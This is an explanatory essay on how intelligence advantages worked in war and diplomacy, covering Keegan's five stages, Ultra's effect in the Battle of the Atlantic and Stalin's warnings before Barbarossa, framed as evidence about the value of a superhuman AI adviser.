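# Intelligence and information advantage in war and statecraft: the historical cases and what they show about a superhuman adviser

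## How knowledge becomes advantage, and why the cases matter for AI

A state has an information advantage when it knows more than a rival about facts that bear on the contest between them, such as where the rival's ships are, what its negotiators will settle for, or how far its weapons programme has come. In the twentieth century a few governments gained this advantage on a large scale through broken codes, spies, aerial photographs and better scientists, and historians have argued ever since about how much it helped them. That argument now bears on artificial intelligence, because it concerns how much power a government or company would gain if it alone had an adviser that outthought every human expert.

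The simplest adviser of this sort is an oracle AI, which acts on the world only by answering questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom discussed the idea in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). Bostrom later argued that an oracle could still give its operator great power, because the operator might ask it for step-by-step instructions and have people follow them. *Superintelligence 15* (2014), Katja Grace's reading-group guide to his chapter on the subject, notes that even an oracle that works as intended may be misused.

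No government has yet had sole use of a superhuman adviser, meaning an AI that gives better answers and plans than the best human experts in every field but relies on people to carry them out. The closest evidence of what one would be worth comes from the history of intelligence in war and diplomacy, where one side sometimes knew much more than the other but people still had to decide and act. The comparison is loose, because a broken code supplies facts, while a superhuman adviser would also supply reasoning.

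### Intelligence and warning

Intelligence here means information about a rival, not cleverness. It is usually secret, and someone collects and interprets it for a person who must decide. The British military historian John Keegan (2012), in *Inteligencia militar*, the Spanish edition of his *Intelligence in War* (2003), lists the usual ways of getting it: espionage in all its forms (human intelligence), interception of the rival's communications (signals intelligence), and observation by eye or with cameras and sensors on aircraft and satellites. An intercepted message that codebreakers manage to read is called a decrypt. Even when they cannot read the messages, they may still learn a good deal from who is transmitting, how much and from where, which is called traffic analysis.

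People who study surprise attacks also distinguish strategic warning, the knowledge that an attack is likely, from tactical warning, the knowledge of where, when and with what it will come. A government can have plenty of strategic warning but no tactical warning, which leaves it worried but without enough information to move its forces. Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, stresses this difference. In a review of his book *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, Burkett (2017) reports Dahl's view that leaders had general warning before the worst surprises but lacked specific warning they could act on.

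### Five stages from a secret to an action

To assess how useful intelligence is in war, Keegan first divided its path into five stages: acquisition, delivery, acceptance, interpretation and implementation. A report has to get through all five, and an invented case shows how it can fail at each. An island state has a fuel depot that its neighbour plans to seize at dawn on Friday, and the island needs to obtain the neighbour's order to its fleet.

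Someone must first acquire the information. Some of what a government wants to know is in newspapers and specialist journals, and Keegan recalls a CIA director who warned his analysts not to waste effort hunting for what anybody could look up there. Finding what a rival most wants to hide usually takes clandestine work, which can fail. In the island's case, if the neighbour's admiral sends his order by courier instead of by radio, the listening station picks up nothing and there is no report.

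Keegan thinks delivery is often the hardest stage, especially for a spy, because the other side may be watching him and may arrest him at the meeting place. Information also becomes outdated. Suppose the admiral does use the radio and the islanders intercept his order on Tuesday, but their codebreakers take until Saturday to read it.

Then the recipient has to believe it. A decision-maker's readiness to believe intelligence and act on it is called receptivity. An agent may be working for the enemy, and an honest agent may be mistaken. An intercepted message looks more trustworthy, but it can be planted, or it can be true but incomplete. Keegan cites the American secretary of state Henry Stimson, who warned that reading a man's correspondence is not the same as reading his mind. On the island, the decrypt arrives on Wednesday and the defence minister throws it out. He has little receptivity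 left because a double agent sold him a false invasion date in the spring.

Information needs interpretation because most of it comes in scraps. Experts piece them together, disagree about which ones matter, and sometimes leave a senior officer to make an inspired guess. The minister might believe every word of the decrypt and still go wrong, because it gives only a sailing time and his staff assume it refers to the exercise the neighbour's fleet holds every autumn.

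The last step is implementation. Intelligence officers do not command fleets, so they have to persuade the people who do, and even the most exact report does not solve a commander's problem for him. The report's value also keeps changing with events. Everyone on the island may agree about Friday and find that the only warships able to meet the enemy are in dry dock. Or the warships may be ready, but the minister keeps them away from the depot because an ambush would reveal to the neighbour that its cipher is broken. This is called source protection, and it can prevent a government from using a secret for the purpose that made it valuable.

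If a report had a four in five chance of passing each of the five stages, and the chances were independent, it would pass all five with probability 0.8⁵, or about one in three. An adviser that never misinterpreted anything would remove one of the five risks and raise the figure to 0.8⁴, or about two in five. These numbers are made up, and independence is the least realistic assumption. In his 1978 article *Analysis, War, and Decision*, the political scientist Richard Betts described analysis and decision as interacting rather than sequential. A leader who expects an attack asks for more listening stations and reads what they send, while a leader who has ruled out an attack may get less intelligence and believe less of it. One person's receptivity can therefore raise or lower several of the five chances together.

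Betts and Dahl disagree about who is usually at fault when a warning fails. Betts wrote that in the best-known failures, decision-makers made the worst mistakes most often, analysts occasionally, and collectors of information seldom. Dahl also thinks policymakers must be willing to accept intelligence, but when they reject a report, he blames its lack of clarity or precision. Burkett, a member of the CIA's history staff, considers this a drawback of Dahl's book. It makes the theory hard to refute, since any rejected warning can be called too vague afterwards. A useful test would be to look at cases where leaders received precise, well-sourced tactical warnings and rejected them anyway. Such cases favour Betts, and they would count against the hope that a better adviser would be enough.

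Keegan drew his scheme from battles and campaigns. In *Intelligence in War*, a review for the CIA's journal, Michael Warner complained that Keegan's book leaves out strategic intelligence, the kind that presidents and cabinets use to set policy in peace and war. The five stages fit cabinet decisions well enough, except that the action in the last stage may be a revised offer at a conference instead of a fleet movement.

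### Three meanings of "decisive"

Keegan concluded that force counts for more than foreknowledge. Gregory Elder (2006), in *Intelligence in War*, an essay that borrows Keegan's title, answered that intelligence can be decisive. Their disagreement is partly over the meaning of "decisive". Writing about Tannenberg, the German victory over a Russian army in August 1914, Elder says in a single sentence that intelligence "did not win the battle" and that it played a decisive role in how the Germans used their troops. Both statements can be true because "decisive" has several meanings.

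It can mean that intelligence changed the result of a battle. It can mean that intelligence changed how long a war lasted or how much it cost. Or it can mean that intelligence changed who won the war. None of these implies the next. A fleet can win a battle through a broken code in a war that its side was going to win in any case, and years of small savings in ships and fuel can shorten a war without deciding any battle that people remember. (In diplomacy the equivalents are the terms of one agreement, the price of getting it, and who comes out of the rivalry ahead.)

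Harry Hinsley distinguished the second and third meanings with some care. He worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, during the Second World War and later wrote the official history of British intelligence in that war. In his lecture *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, Hinsley (1992) rejected the claim that Ultra, the Allied name for intelligence from high-grade enemy ciphers, had won the war by itself. He just as firmly rejected the idea that it had made only a marginal difference. Langhorne (2017), in *Hinsley, Francis Harry, 1918-1998*, reports Hinsley's verdict that Ultra was a "war-shortener" rather than a "war winner".

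An AI adviser that shortens a war its owner would have won anyway saves lives and money. The effect is very different if the adviser lets the losing side win, because that changes who governs.

Suppose an admiral would have lost without decrypted enemy messages, and would also have lost without his aircraft carriers. Both were necessary, so it makes little sense to ask which of them "really" won the battle. A lot of writing on whether knowledge or force matters more gets stuck on this question.

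### Counterfactuals

All three meanings involve a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened had one thing been different. If a broken code changed a battle, the battle would have gone differently had the code not been broken. Many historians distrust counterfactuals, and A. J. P. Taylor wrote that a historian should never deal in them. The political scientist James Fearon (1991) argued in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* that anyone who makes claims about causes can hardly avoid them. When nobody can run an experiment, an analyst who thinks that C caused E has only two strategies. The analyst can imagine the same case without C and ask whether E would still have happened, or compare similar real cases with and without C to see whether E tends to occur with C.

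Fearon's reason is statistical. The degrees of freedom in a comparison are the number of cases, minus the number of explanatory variables, minus one. A single battle with one proposed cause gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. An analyst can't draw a causal conclusion from negative degrees of freedom, so they have to add cases, real or imaginary. Real cases are scarce, and even eight wars and crises leave only three degrees of freedom if there are four candidate causes, such as intelligence, troop numbers, equipment and luck.

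Nobody can check the answer to an imagined case, but an analyst who compares real cases may overlook some way in which they differ. A state rich enough to employ thousands of codebreakers can usually build more ships as well, so a naive comparison would credit the codebreakers with victories that were due to the extra ships. To avoid this error, the analyst needs cases in which the proposed cause does not vary systematically with the causes left out of the account. Fearon shows that comparing real cases therefore still depends on a counterfactual, because the analyst has to believe that if the cases had differed in the proposed cause, the omitted causes would have stayed much the same. He does not prefer either strategy, and asks only that people make their counterfactuals explicit and defend them.

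Hinsley separates the direct influence of a piece of intelligence from its effect on the course of the war. Ordinary research can establish the direct influence by finding out what a decrypt contained, when it reached a commander, what else the commander knew, and what orders followed. Judging the effect on the war requires what he calls "counter-factual history", which he thought difficult and even dubious, but necessary for understanding Ultra's significance. To limit the risk, he tries to depart as little as possible from what the records show the intelligence did. He is willing to estimate how long the Allies would have had to delay the invasion of France without Ultra, but not to say whether the Soviet Union would have defeated Germany in the meantime or what the Allies would have decided about the atom bomb.

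By that rule, the three meanings of "decisive" are not equally safe. Claiming that intelligence decided a battle requires few assumptions about what would have happened without it. Claiming that it changed the length of a war requires more, and claiming that it determined who won requires the most, because people could have acted differently at every step. An admiral without decrypts would have flown more patrols, questioned more prisoners and kept more ships in reserve, so the fair comparison is with the next best information he could have had, not with total ignorance.

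### The bias in the famous cases

The cases historians write about are not a random sample. Surprise attacks lead to inquiries, which produce documents, but a warning that works may leave no record, because the enemy calls off the attack or the government keeps quiet about how it knew. Burkett grants that successes tend to become "nonevents", or that the public hears of them only 25 to 30 years later. Ultra stayed secret until the 1970s, and Hinsley points out that until then the standard histories did not mention it, even when describing campaigns it had shaped. In their introduction to an interview with Betts, editors at War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, wrote that successes far outnumber failures and attract less attention. Intelligence officers have a sourer version, "Every event is an operational success or an intelligence failure", which opens *Intelligence and Surprise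 Attack*, another review of Dahl's book, in Strategic Studies Quarterly.

Studying only disasters can also mislead about causes. Suppose leaders dismissed a warning before nine of ten surprise attacks, but also dismissed 900 of the 1,000 warnings that came to nothing. They were usually right to dismiss warnings, and they did so at the same rate whether or not an attack followed, so the habit does not explain why the attacks succeeded. Nobody can discover this by studying disasters alone. Dahl therefore looked for nonevents, and his book lists 227 unsuccessful plots and attacks against American targets between 1987 and 2012.

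Authors also introduce bias when they pick examples to suit a thesis. Elder chose five battles, and in all five good intelligence helped the winner. Keegan's choices lean the other way and include a battle in which the defenders knew nearly everything and lost. *Intelligence in War* (2007), a review of Keegan's book, finds him convincing but objects that with so much history to draw on "you can prove anything, as long as you select the right examples". Famous codebreaking victories make knowledge look more valuable than it usually is, and notorious surprises make it look less valuable. The record from 1917 to 1962 is full of both, so a tally of wins and losses would be a poor measure of how often superior knowledge helps. The documents are more useful for tracing a particular report from the intercept to the order it led to, or to the desk where it stopped.

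## Ultra and the Battle of the Atlantic, 1941–1945

In the Battle of the Atlantic, Germany tried to cut Britain's supply lines by sinking merchant ships crossing the ocean, mainly from North America. German submarines, called U-boats, sank about 2,750 merchant and passenger ships over the whole war. Many merchant ships travelled in convoys, groups under naval escort, and a commander who knew where the U-boats were waiting could send a convoy around them.

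U-boats regularly radioed their positions to headquarters, and for much of the war the British could read these messages. The campaign is unusually good for measuring what an information advantage was worth because, on any given day, the British knew where some U-boats were but not others. Researchers can therefore compare thousands of small cases.

### From a position report to a rerouted convoy

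U-boat radio operators enciphered their messages on Enigma, a machine with a keyboard and a set of lamps. Pressing a key sent a current through a plugboard, then through three rotors with scrambled wiring, into a reflector and back to light the lamp for the cipher letter. At least one rotor turned after every letter, so the same key lit different lamps as the message went on. Anyone with an Enigma in the same starting state could turn the cipher back into German, so the navy changed the settings daily. The settings included the position of a ring on each rotor, the wiring of the plugboard, and the choice and order of three rotors from a set of eight, which alone allowed 8 × 7 × 6 = 336 arrangements.

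The codebreakers at Bletchley Park usually began with a crib, a guess at part of the original text. Weather reports were a good source because their wording hardly changed. Some began "VONVONWEWABOULOGNE", meaning "from weather station Boulogne". British aircraft sometimes laid mines in a chosen area just so that the Germans would send a predictable message about them. The codebreakers lined up the crib with the cipher text and used the result to set up a bombe, an electromechanical machine that Alan Turing and Gordon Welchman had developed. The bombe ran through possible Enigma settings and eliminated those that could not have turned the crib into the cipher text.

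A bombe could do about 50 runs a day, so one machine needed almost a week to test all 336 rotor orders, according to *Captured Kriegsmarine Enigma Documents at Bletchley Park* (Erskine, 2008). In June 1941 Bletchley had five bombes, and the naval codebreakers could generally use only one. Turing therefore invented a statistical method, Banburismus, which compared pairs of messages from the same day to work out which rotors were in two of the three slots. This left between 3 and 60 rotor orders to test. But the method required at least 300 messages a day, as well as the tables the Germans used to disguise each message's starting position.

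Once the codebreakers had a day's settings, Bletchley could read that day's messages, translate them and send them to the Operational Intelligence Centre in London, where the Admiralty tracked the U-boats. About a third of these decrypts gave a U-boat's position on the German navy's grid, usually to within a square 11 kilometres across. Shore stations could also locate a U-boat by taking bearings on its radio signal, but typically only to an area of about 100 by 100 miles.

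Oehlen (2025), in *Enigma*, follows one convoy through this process, using an account by the German naval historian Jürgen Rohwer. Convoy SC48 left Nova Scotia for Liverpool on 5 October 1941. On the morning of 12 October Bletchley broke the settings for 10 October, and at 8:30 its staff began deciphering and translating. At 10:40 they told the Operational Intelligence Centre about four U-boats in the convoy's way. Half an hour later London advised Washington to reroute the convoy, and by 13:15 the Americans had done so. Three days later another U-boat, U-553, met SC48 by chance, and the convoy lost three ships. Bletchley decrypted the orders to U-553 and the U-boats around it 26 hours too late.

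### Captured books and the blackout of 1942

Bletchley needed captured documents as well as mathematics and machines. The Royal Navy took the settings for February 1941 from the German trawler Krebs, and Bletchley used them to reconstruct the tables it needed for Banburismus. The Navy then captured the June settings from the weather ship München in May and the July settings from another weather ship, Lauenburg, in June. On 9 May a boarding party also found more codebooks on the submarine U-110. For a few weeks Bletchley could read naval messages within hours of transmission. By the time the captured settings expired, the codebreakers had seen enough ordinary traffic to make good cribs of their own.

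Losses then fell. Hinsley reports that U-boats sank an average of 282,000 tons of shipping a month in the four months to the end of June 1941, and 120,000 tons a month from July to December. Allowing for the growing number of U-boats, he estimates the saving at about 1.5 million tons, or 350 ships. Part of the fall came from Germany moving 21 U-boats, a third of its operational fleet, to the Mediterranean during those months. Oehlen, who counts ships lost each month instead of tonnage, sees little change around the first break into the cipher and suspects that the Allies were still learning how to use the intelligence.

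On 1 February 1942 the Atlantic U-boats switched to an Enigma with a fourth rotor, and Bletchley could not read their messages for more than ten months. It had already worked out the new rotor's wiring, but Banburismus would now have needed 26 times as many messages, about 7,800 a day, far more than the U-boats ever sent. The Germans had also replaced their weather codebook twelve days earlier, which deprived Bletchley of its best cribs.

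The weather book mattered because the Germans sent the same information twice. A U-boat shortened its weather report with the codebook and then enciphered it on Enigma. A station on shore deciphered the report and broadcast the data in a weaker cipher, which Bletchley could read. With the right edition of the codebook, Bletchley could turn the broadcast data back into the exact text the U-boat had enciphered. On 30 October 1942 two British sailors, Anthony Fasson and Colin Grazier, recovered the new edition from the sinking U-559 and drowned when it went down. Tommy Brown, a 16-year-old canteen assistant who had helped them, survived. The codebreakers received the books on 24 November and broke the U-boat cipher again on 13 December.

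U-boats sank two to three times as many ships during the blackout as before it. This increase is a poor measure of Ultra's value, because the United States had just entered the war and the U-boats had moved to its coast to attack the shipping there. Oehlen gives this as a reason not to draw conclusions from the monthly totals.

A shorter gap came in March 1943, when the Germans changed the weather book again. The codebreakers regained access within nine days by using another codebook from U-559, but the worst convoy battles also came that month. Clay Blair, an American historian who wrote a two-volume history of the U-boat war, considered March an anomaly. According to a Naval Submarine League article summarising his argument, the Allies lost 635,000 tons that month, against 360,000 in February and 328,000 in April, and the gap in decrypts may have been a direct cause. Hinsley instead thinks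 there were too many U-boats to steer around.

From the end of March, Allied escorts attacked the U-boats around the convoys, and in May the German navy withdrew its U-boats from the North Atlantic. Hinsley gives Ultra sole credit for the rerouting of convoys but calls it only one factor in this offensive. The escorts also had long-range air cover, better radar, shipboard direction finders and support from small aircraft carriers. Scientists had also advised on convoy size and depth charges.

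Meanwhile the German navy was reading Allied messages. In a 1993 talk at Cambridge, Hinsley said that it had read a British cipher, which the Americans also used for convoy escorts, from 1940 to the end of 1942. According to the BBC's *Bletchley Park's contribution to WW2 'over-rated'* (2020), John Ferris, who wrote the authorised history of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, thinks Germany was ahead in codebreaking early in the war because British communications were so insecure. It is hard to say how much this helped the U-boats, because many of the German records were lost during or just after the war. Rielage (2006) calls the effect on the main convoy battles an important unanswered question. Allied decrypts in these years were valuable partly because they offset German ones.

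### How many ships the decrypts saved

Oehlen, an economist at Stockholm University, has made the most detailed attempt to measure Ultra's effect. He collected all 43,272 U-boat decrypts that the British National Archives holds for the period from December 1942 to the end of the war. He used software to extract the text, then matched the decrypts day by day with the records of 676 U-boats and the ships they sank. When he checked the software against 100 decrypts he had coded by hand, it found 42 of the 47 position reports and produced no false ones.

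He began with the German navy's schedule for changing its cipher settings. The navy changed the plugboard settings daily but the rotor order and rings only on odd dates, so on even dates the codebreakers could reuse part of the previous day's solution. Between November 1943 and May 1945, they took an average of 30 hours to break the settings, but were about 8 hours faster on even dates than on odd ones. If faster codebreaking saved ships, losses should also have followed a two-day cycle, and it is hard to think of anything else that would produce one. In the periods when Bletchley was reading the cipher, U-boats hit 23 percent fewer merchant ships on even dates, or about one ship fewer every six days. U-boat losses showed no such cycle.

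The evidence from this test is suggestive but not strong. Even dates had 0.17 fewer ship losses a day, but they also had 0.12 fewer in the periods when Bletchley could not read the cipher. Losses were much heavier in those periods, so the 0.12 difference was only 6 percent and statistically indistinguishable from zero. However, the margins of error are so wide that the two differences are also statistically indistinguishable from each other.

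Oehlen's main test is an event study, which compares subjects before and after something happens to some of them. For each day, he compared the U-boats whose positions the decrypts revealed with U-boats on patrol that no decrypt had located that day or in the previous five days. He followed both groups from five days before to five days after. The study allows for fixed differences between U-boats, such as a better captain, and for anything that affected the whole fleet on a given date.

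An average U-boat sank 0.89 merchant ships per 100 days on patrol. After a decrypt revealed its position, that rate fell by 0.72, or about 80 percent, for at least five days. The danger to the U-boat itself rose only slightly. Five days after the decrypt, it was 1.1 percentage points less likely to have survived than the U-boats in the comparison group, which amounts to one extra U-boat sunk for every 90 such decrypts.

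These figures measure the effect of the decrypts only if the located U-boats would otherwise have fared like the rest. Oehlen has some evidence that they would have, since the two groups had similar trends in the five days before the report and the results barely changed when he left out messages that mentioned a convoy. Decrypts without a position had almost no effect on sinkings, so the information in the messages seems to have mattered, not just the radio signals, which the Allies could take bearings on.

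But captains did not report their positions at random. A captain who was heading home or short of fuel might send a report, and would then sink fewer ships whether or not the British read it. Similar trends before the report do not rule this out, because he could have changed his plans and reported on the same day. The located U-boats were also farther west than the others. When Oehlen reweighted the comparison group to correct for differences like this, the drop was between 0.55 and 0.68 ships per 100 days. That is half to two-thirds of the average in the reweighted samples, so the 80 percent figure is probably too high.

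Oehlen multiplied the drop of 0.0072 ships a day by six days and by 7,443 position reports to estimate that rerouting saved about 322 ships. He then simulated a U-boat fleet without the extra losses that the decrypts caused. About six more U-boats would have been on patrol on an average day, and they would have sunk another 99 ships, which brings the total saved to 421. U-boats actually sank 601 merchant ships in the same period, so Ultra prevented about 40 percent of the potential losses and, at 16 deaths per ship, saved about 6,700 lives. If the smallest of the reweighted estimates is right, rerouting saved about 245 ships, and the share of losses prevented falls to 36 percent.

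A cruder comparison gives a similar result. Oehlen compared the four months before the December 1942 break with the four months after it, using Italian and Japanese submarines, whose situation had not changed, as the comparison group. German submarines sank 0.8 fewer ships a day after the break, a reduction of 32 percent. This support is weak because the Italians and Japanese sank few ships and fought mostly in waters unaffected by the North Atlantic winter.

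Oehlen estimates that the benefits of the codebreaking were 14.6 times its cost. Replacing 421 ships would have cost about $16 billion in today's money, while Bletchley cost at least £12 million during the war, or about $1.1 billion today. The estimate omits American spending on codebreaking, but it also omits the value of the cargoes and lives saved and of everything Ultra did outside the Atlantic.

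His total has other weaknesses, some of which he points out. He ignores the submarines that refuelled other U-boats at sea, which probably makes Ultra's effect look too small. He also ignores that heavier losses early on would have left fewer ships to sink later, which makes the effect look too large. And he doesn't allow for the substitutes the Admiralty would have found for the decrypts.

The biggest gap in his estimate is the period before December 1942, when the decrypts he used begin. By then the U-boats had already sunk about three-quarters of the merchant ships they would sink in the war. His estimate therefore leaves out both the rerouting of 1941, which Hinsley thought so valuable, and the blackout. It also doesn't show whether the ships that survived shortened the war.

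### Why the Allies rerouted freely and attacked sparingly

A government that acts on a secret may give it away. Oehlen models this trade-off as a two-period game. In each period the Allies choose s, which can represent the number of ships they try to save or U-boats they try to sink. Their payoff is s − s²/(2θ), where θ is larger if they can read Enigma, because good information makes success easier. If they cared only about the present, they would choose s = θ.

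The Germans see the result only through random noise, spread evenly over a range of width φ. After the first period they can pay for a better cipher, which reduces the Allies to the lower θ. In equilibrium they pay only if the Allies do better than an enemy without decrypts could possibly have done, even with luck. The Allies know this and hold back at first, choosing

s₁ = θH × [1 − β(θH − θL) / (2φ)]

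where θH and θL are the values of θ with and without decrypts and β is the weight they put on the future.

Some invented numbers show why noise matters. Suppose θH is 10, θL is 4 and β is 1. If φ is 12, the Allies choose 7.5 instead of 10, which reduces the chance of a new German cipher from 50 percent to 29 percent. If φ is 60, the chance is only 10 percent even at 10, so the Allies gain little by holding back. They choose 9.5, which reduces the chance to 9 percent.

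The German navy knew how many U-boats it had sent out, roughly where they were and how many had not come back. It knew much less about how many merchant ships were at sea or how many its U-boats should have found. Sinking U-boats therefore gave the Germans a less noisy signal that their codes had been broken than rerouting ships did, which fits the pattern in the event study. The model also predicts that the Allies would use Ultra more boldly near the end of the war, when they would not need it for much longer, and that the British would be more cautious than the Americans because they depended more on the Atlantic.

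Oehlen finds both patterns. Decrypts that revealed U-boats' positions put them in more danger in 1944–45 than in 1942–43, and in American waters than in British ones. He also finds that the extra danger fell almost entirely on U-boats with above-average captains. The documents also show that commanders worried about exposing the source. The Admiralty forbade operations that might make the enemy suspicious, and Kenneth Knowles, who tracked U-boats for the US Navy, recalled that his British counterpart wanted to protect Ultra "at all costs".

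Oehlen accepts that restraint is not the only explanation. The Allies had too few aircraft and warships, so they would have gone after the most dangerous captains anyway, and by 1944 they had more aircraft and better radar. U-boats were also hard to find even when the Allies knew their position. U-860 reported its exact location in the South Atlantic on 9 June 1944, and the Americans decrypted the message a day later. An American escort carrier was already hunting for the U-boat, but its aircraft did not sight it until 15 June. A shortage of forces explains the difference between British and American waters less well, since the British had land bases much closer to the U-boats.

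Historians disagree about one supposed exception to the restraint. David Kahn wrote that the refuelling submarines were the first U-boats the Allies deliberately hunted with decrypts. In a passage quoted in the blog post *WWII Myths* (2012), Blair called it a myth that decrypts had wiped out these submarines. He agreed, however, that the Allies sank nine of the twelve at the front in the summer of 1943.

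By Hinsley's account, rerouting convoys also risked exposing Ultra. He said the Germans were most suspicious about the Atlantic, because they had more and more U-boats at sea but were sighting fewer convoys. The British spread a story that they had radar that could detect even a submerged U-boat from hundreds of miles away. They told it to their own pilots, who were to repeat it if captured and questioned, and they let captured U-boat crews write home. In the Mediterranean, the British attacked a supply ship only after an aircraft or submarine had sighted it and reported it by radio. The Germans and Italians concluded that Britain had 400 submarines there, when it had 25.

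The German navy investigated its cipher several times and each time concluded that it was secure. Its experts knew that someone could break Enigma in principle, but thought it would take too long to be useful. The Allied messages they decrypted also misled them, because these gave only approximate U-boat positions, which the experts attributed to direction finding. When Karl Dönitz, who had commanded the U-boats, learned decades later that the Allies had broken the cipher, he said, "I have been afraid of this time and again."

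Ultra also let the Allies check whether the Germans believed the false information they were being fed. Bletchley read the signals of the Abwehr, the German military intelligence service, which according to Hinsley enabled the British to catch every spy the Abwehr sent to Britain. They made some of these spies send false reports, then read the Abwehr's messages to see how it reacted. Before the Normandy landings of June 1944, decrypts showed that the Germans were still "radically uncertain" about where and when the invasion would come. The Allies could also read the cipher in which the Japanese embassy in Berlin reported German assessments to Tokyo. But in late May decrypts showed that the Germans had begun to think Normandy likely and were sending reinforcements. The Allies learned this in time to change their plans for Utah beach.

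### How much Ultra shortened the war

Hinsley argued that Ultra shortened the war but did not decide who won it. Britain had survived until June 1941 with little help from Ultra, and had lost Crete in spite of it. The Soviet Union then survived the German invasion, and the United States joined the war in December. He thought the three countries together were bound to defeat Germany eventually.

He then asks when the Allies could have invaded France without Ultra, and considers two scenarios. In the first, the German general Erwin Rommel takes Egypt in the summer of 1942, because the British cannot use decrypts to sink his supply ships and track his army. Malta falls too. The Allies finish conquering North Africa in the summer of 1944 at the earliest, instead of May 1943, and have to postpone the invasion of France. In the second, they give up on the Mediterranean and prepare to cross the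 Channel as soon as they can. But the U-boats have sunk far more ships since 1941 than they did in reality, and the Allies need time to replace those ships and win control of the Atlantic.

Hinsley believed that on either route the invasion would have had to wait until 1946. Even a delay of a few months would have grown, because by 1945 Germany would have finished its coastal defences, acquired jet aircraft and new types of U-boat, and been bombarding Britain at full scale with its V-weapons (flying bombs and rockets). The Allies would also have taken longer to fight their way into Germany after a later landing.

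His estimates of how much Ultra shortened the war varied. In the 1993 talk he first said at least two years and probably four, and later said two, perhaps three, possibly four. A British Academy memoir of him gives a lower estimate, certainly one year and perhaps two. It also reports that he often said the U-boats "would not have done us in", though they would have caused serious shortages.

Ferris thinks even the lower estimate is too high. He told CNN, in an interview that MyJoyOnline reprinted, that Bletchley made victory easier and brought it forward by several months, and that any larger claim was "just unrealistic". He argued that intelligence never wins a war on its own because "you have to have force". But he also wrote, according to a review of his book in the CIA's journal, that Bletchley "matters too much for the history to be understood through myth".

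Blair attacked an earlier link in Hinsley's chain, the danger from the U-boats. He argued that they never came close to cutting off Britain, as Enos, in *Demolishing U-Boat Myths*, explains in a favourable review. Keegan (2007), in *The Battle of the Atlantic*, an article on the website of the Naval Historical Society of Australia, sets Hinsley's claims against Blair's finding that over 99 percent of the ships in transatlantic convoys arrived safely. Oehlen's figures agree with this. Over the whole war a ship had a 0.8 percent chance of being lost on a convoy voyage. The risk was 0.62 percent when Bletchley was reading the cipher and 0.95 percent when it was not, so Ultra may have prevented a large share of the losses even though most ships would have arrived anyway. (About half of the merchant ships that U-boats sank were sailing alone, at risks these figures do not cover.)

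A reply to Blair in the Naval Submarine League's *More About Hitler’s U-Boats* objects that neither the events nor the fears of the people involved support his claim that the U-boat danger was "vastly overblown". Padfield, in *More a Database Than a Book*, complains that Blair does not give his sources in enough detail. The fears are weak evidence of how close Germany came to winning, since one bad month could alarm the Admiralty even if the next was better. But they help explain why the Allies would have put off the invasion if there had been more bad months.

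Oehlen's total partly supports the sceptics about the later part of the war. American yards built 2,710 Liberty ships, the standard wartime freighter, and the United States cancelled hundreds of shipbuilding contracts before the war ended. Losing another 421 ships from December 1942 onwards would have hurt, but the yards could probably have replaced them without a two-year delay. Hinsley's estimate depends more on 1941, when Britain was short of both merchant ships and escorts, and on Egypt in 1942, neither of which is covered by a study like Oehlen's.

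The atomic bomb is another problem for the longer estimates. When someone in the Cambridge audience raised it, Hinsley called it speculation but said the chance of the Allies using the bomb on Germany would have been "quite high" if the war had still been going on. The first bombs were ready in the summer of 1945. If they had forced Germany to surrender, the war in Europe would have ended only months later than it did, even with no Allied army in France.

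## Stalin and the warnings before the German invasion of June 1941

Ultra saved ships because the officers who received it believed it and acted within hours. The Soviet leader, Joseph Stalin, had months of warning that Germany would attack the Soviet Union, and he rejected most of it. The two countries had been partners since August 1939, when they signed a non-aggression pact and secretly agreed to divide Poland. Germany invaded before dawn on 22 June 1941, in Operation Barbarossa. About three million German soldiers and half a million from Germany's allies caught most of the Red Army unprepared.

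### What reached Moscow

Hitler signed the order for Barbarossa on 18 December 1940. Soviet military intelligence in Berlin reported its existence ten days later, as the political scientist Cynthia Roberts notes in *H-Diplo Roundtable XX-30*, by Pons, Gorodetsky and colleagues (2019). Early in 1941 an undercover source in Berlin reported that Germany had definitely decided on war that year. Captured saboteurs told Soviet border guards much the same, and railway workers saw huge numbers of German soldiers moving east, according to the journalist Jesse Greenspan. Gateway to Russia's *Did Stalin know Germany was going to attack the USSR?* describes a report of 17 April from an agent in Prague, who put the attack in the second half of June. His source was a high-ranking German officer posing as an engineer at the Skoda works.

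The best-known warnings came from Richard Sorge, an agent of Soviet military intelligence in Tokyo. He was a German newspaper correspondent there, a member of the Nazi Party and a trusted friend of the German ambassador, Eugen Ott. In May two officers arrived from Berlin to brief Ott on the invasion, and Sorge told Moscow that Germany had 150 divisions ready, as Oleson (2024) recounts in *Richard Sorge*. On 30 May he reported that the attack would begin in the second half of June and that Ott was 95 percent certain of war.

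Britain and the United States also sent warnings. Winston Churchill wrote to Stalin in June 1940 about Germany's growing power and again in the spring of 1941, this time drawing on solid intelligence. British officials told the Soviet ambassador in London, Ivan Maisky, where German forces were gathering. To protect their source, they did not tell him that they knew this from Enigma decrypts, the one detail that might have made the warning convincing. On 21 June Maisky wrote to Moscow that he still thought an attack unlikely.

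Historians give different totals for the warnings. Barton Whaley, an American scholar of deception, listed 84 that he believed had reached Soviet intelligence, according to Stine's (1974) review of his book *Codeword Barbarossa*. In *What Stalin Knew*, the CIA historian Donald Steury (2006) cites a count of 87 credible warnings that Stalin himself received in 1940–41. Greenspan mentions a claim that Soviet intelligence named the right date, or almost the right date, 47 times in the last ten days before the invasion. If that is true, 84 looks low for the whole period, so the counts probably used different definitions of a separate warning.

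Hindsight can also inflate the number of warnings. Steury, reviewing a book by the retired CIA officer David Murphy, thought Murphy had accepted too many reports as warnings of the attack. German troop movements in July 1940 need not have had anything to do with an invasion. Nor did Hitler's trip to the Baltic coast in May 1941, when he visited two battleships.

### Why the warnings were easy to doubt

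By 21 June, at least fourteen of the dates or periods that agents had given Stalin for the attack had already passed. An article on the military history site Weapons and Warfare lists them, including "March 1941", 6 April, 20 April, 18 May, 25 May and 15 June. Sorge added to the confusion. He reported that the invasion would come in the latter half of June, and two days later he sent another dispatch saying it was expected around 15 June. Armies postpone attacks, so an agent whose date passes may still have a good source, but Stalin had reason to discount the next date he heard. He also knew that it would soon be too late in the year for Germany to begin.

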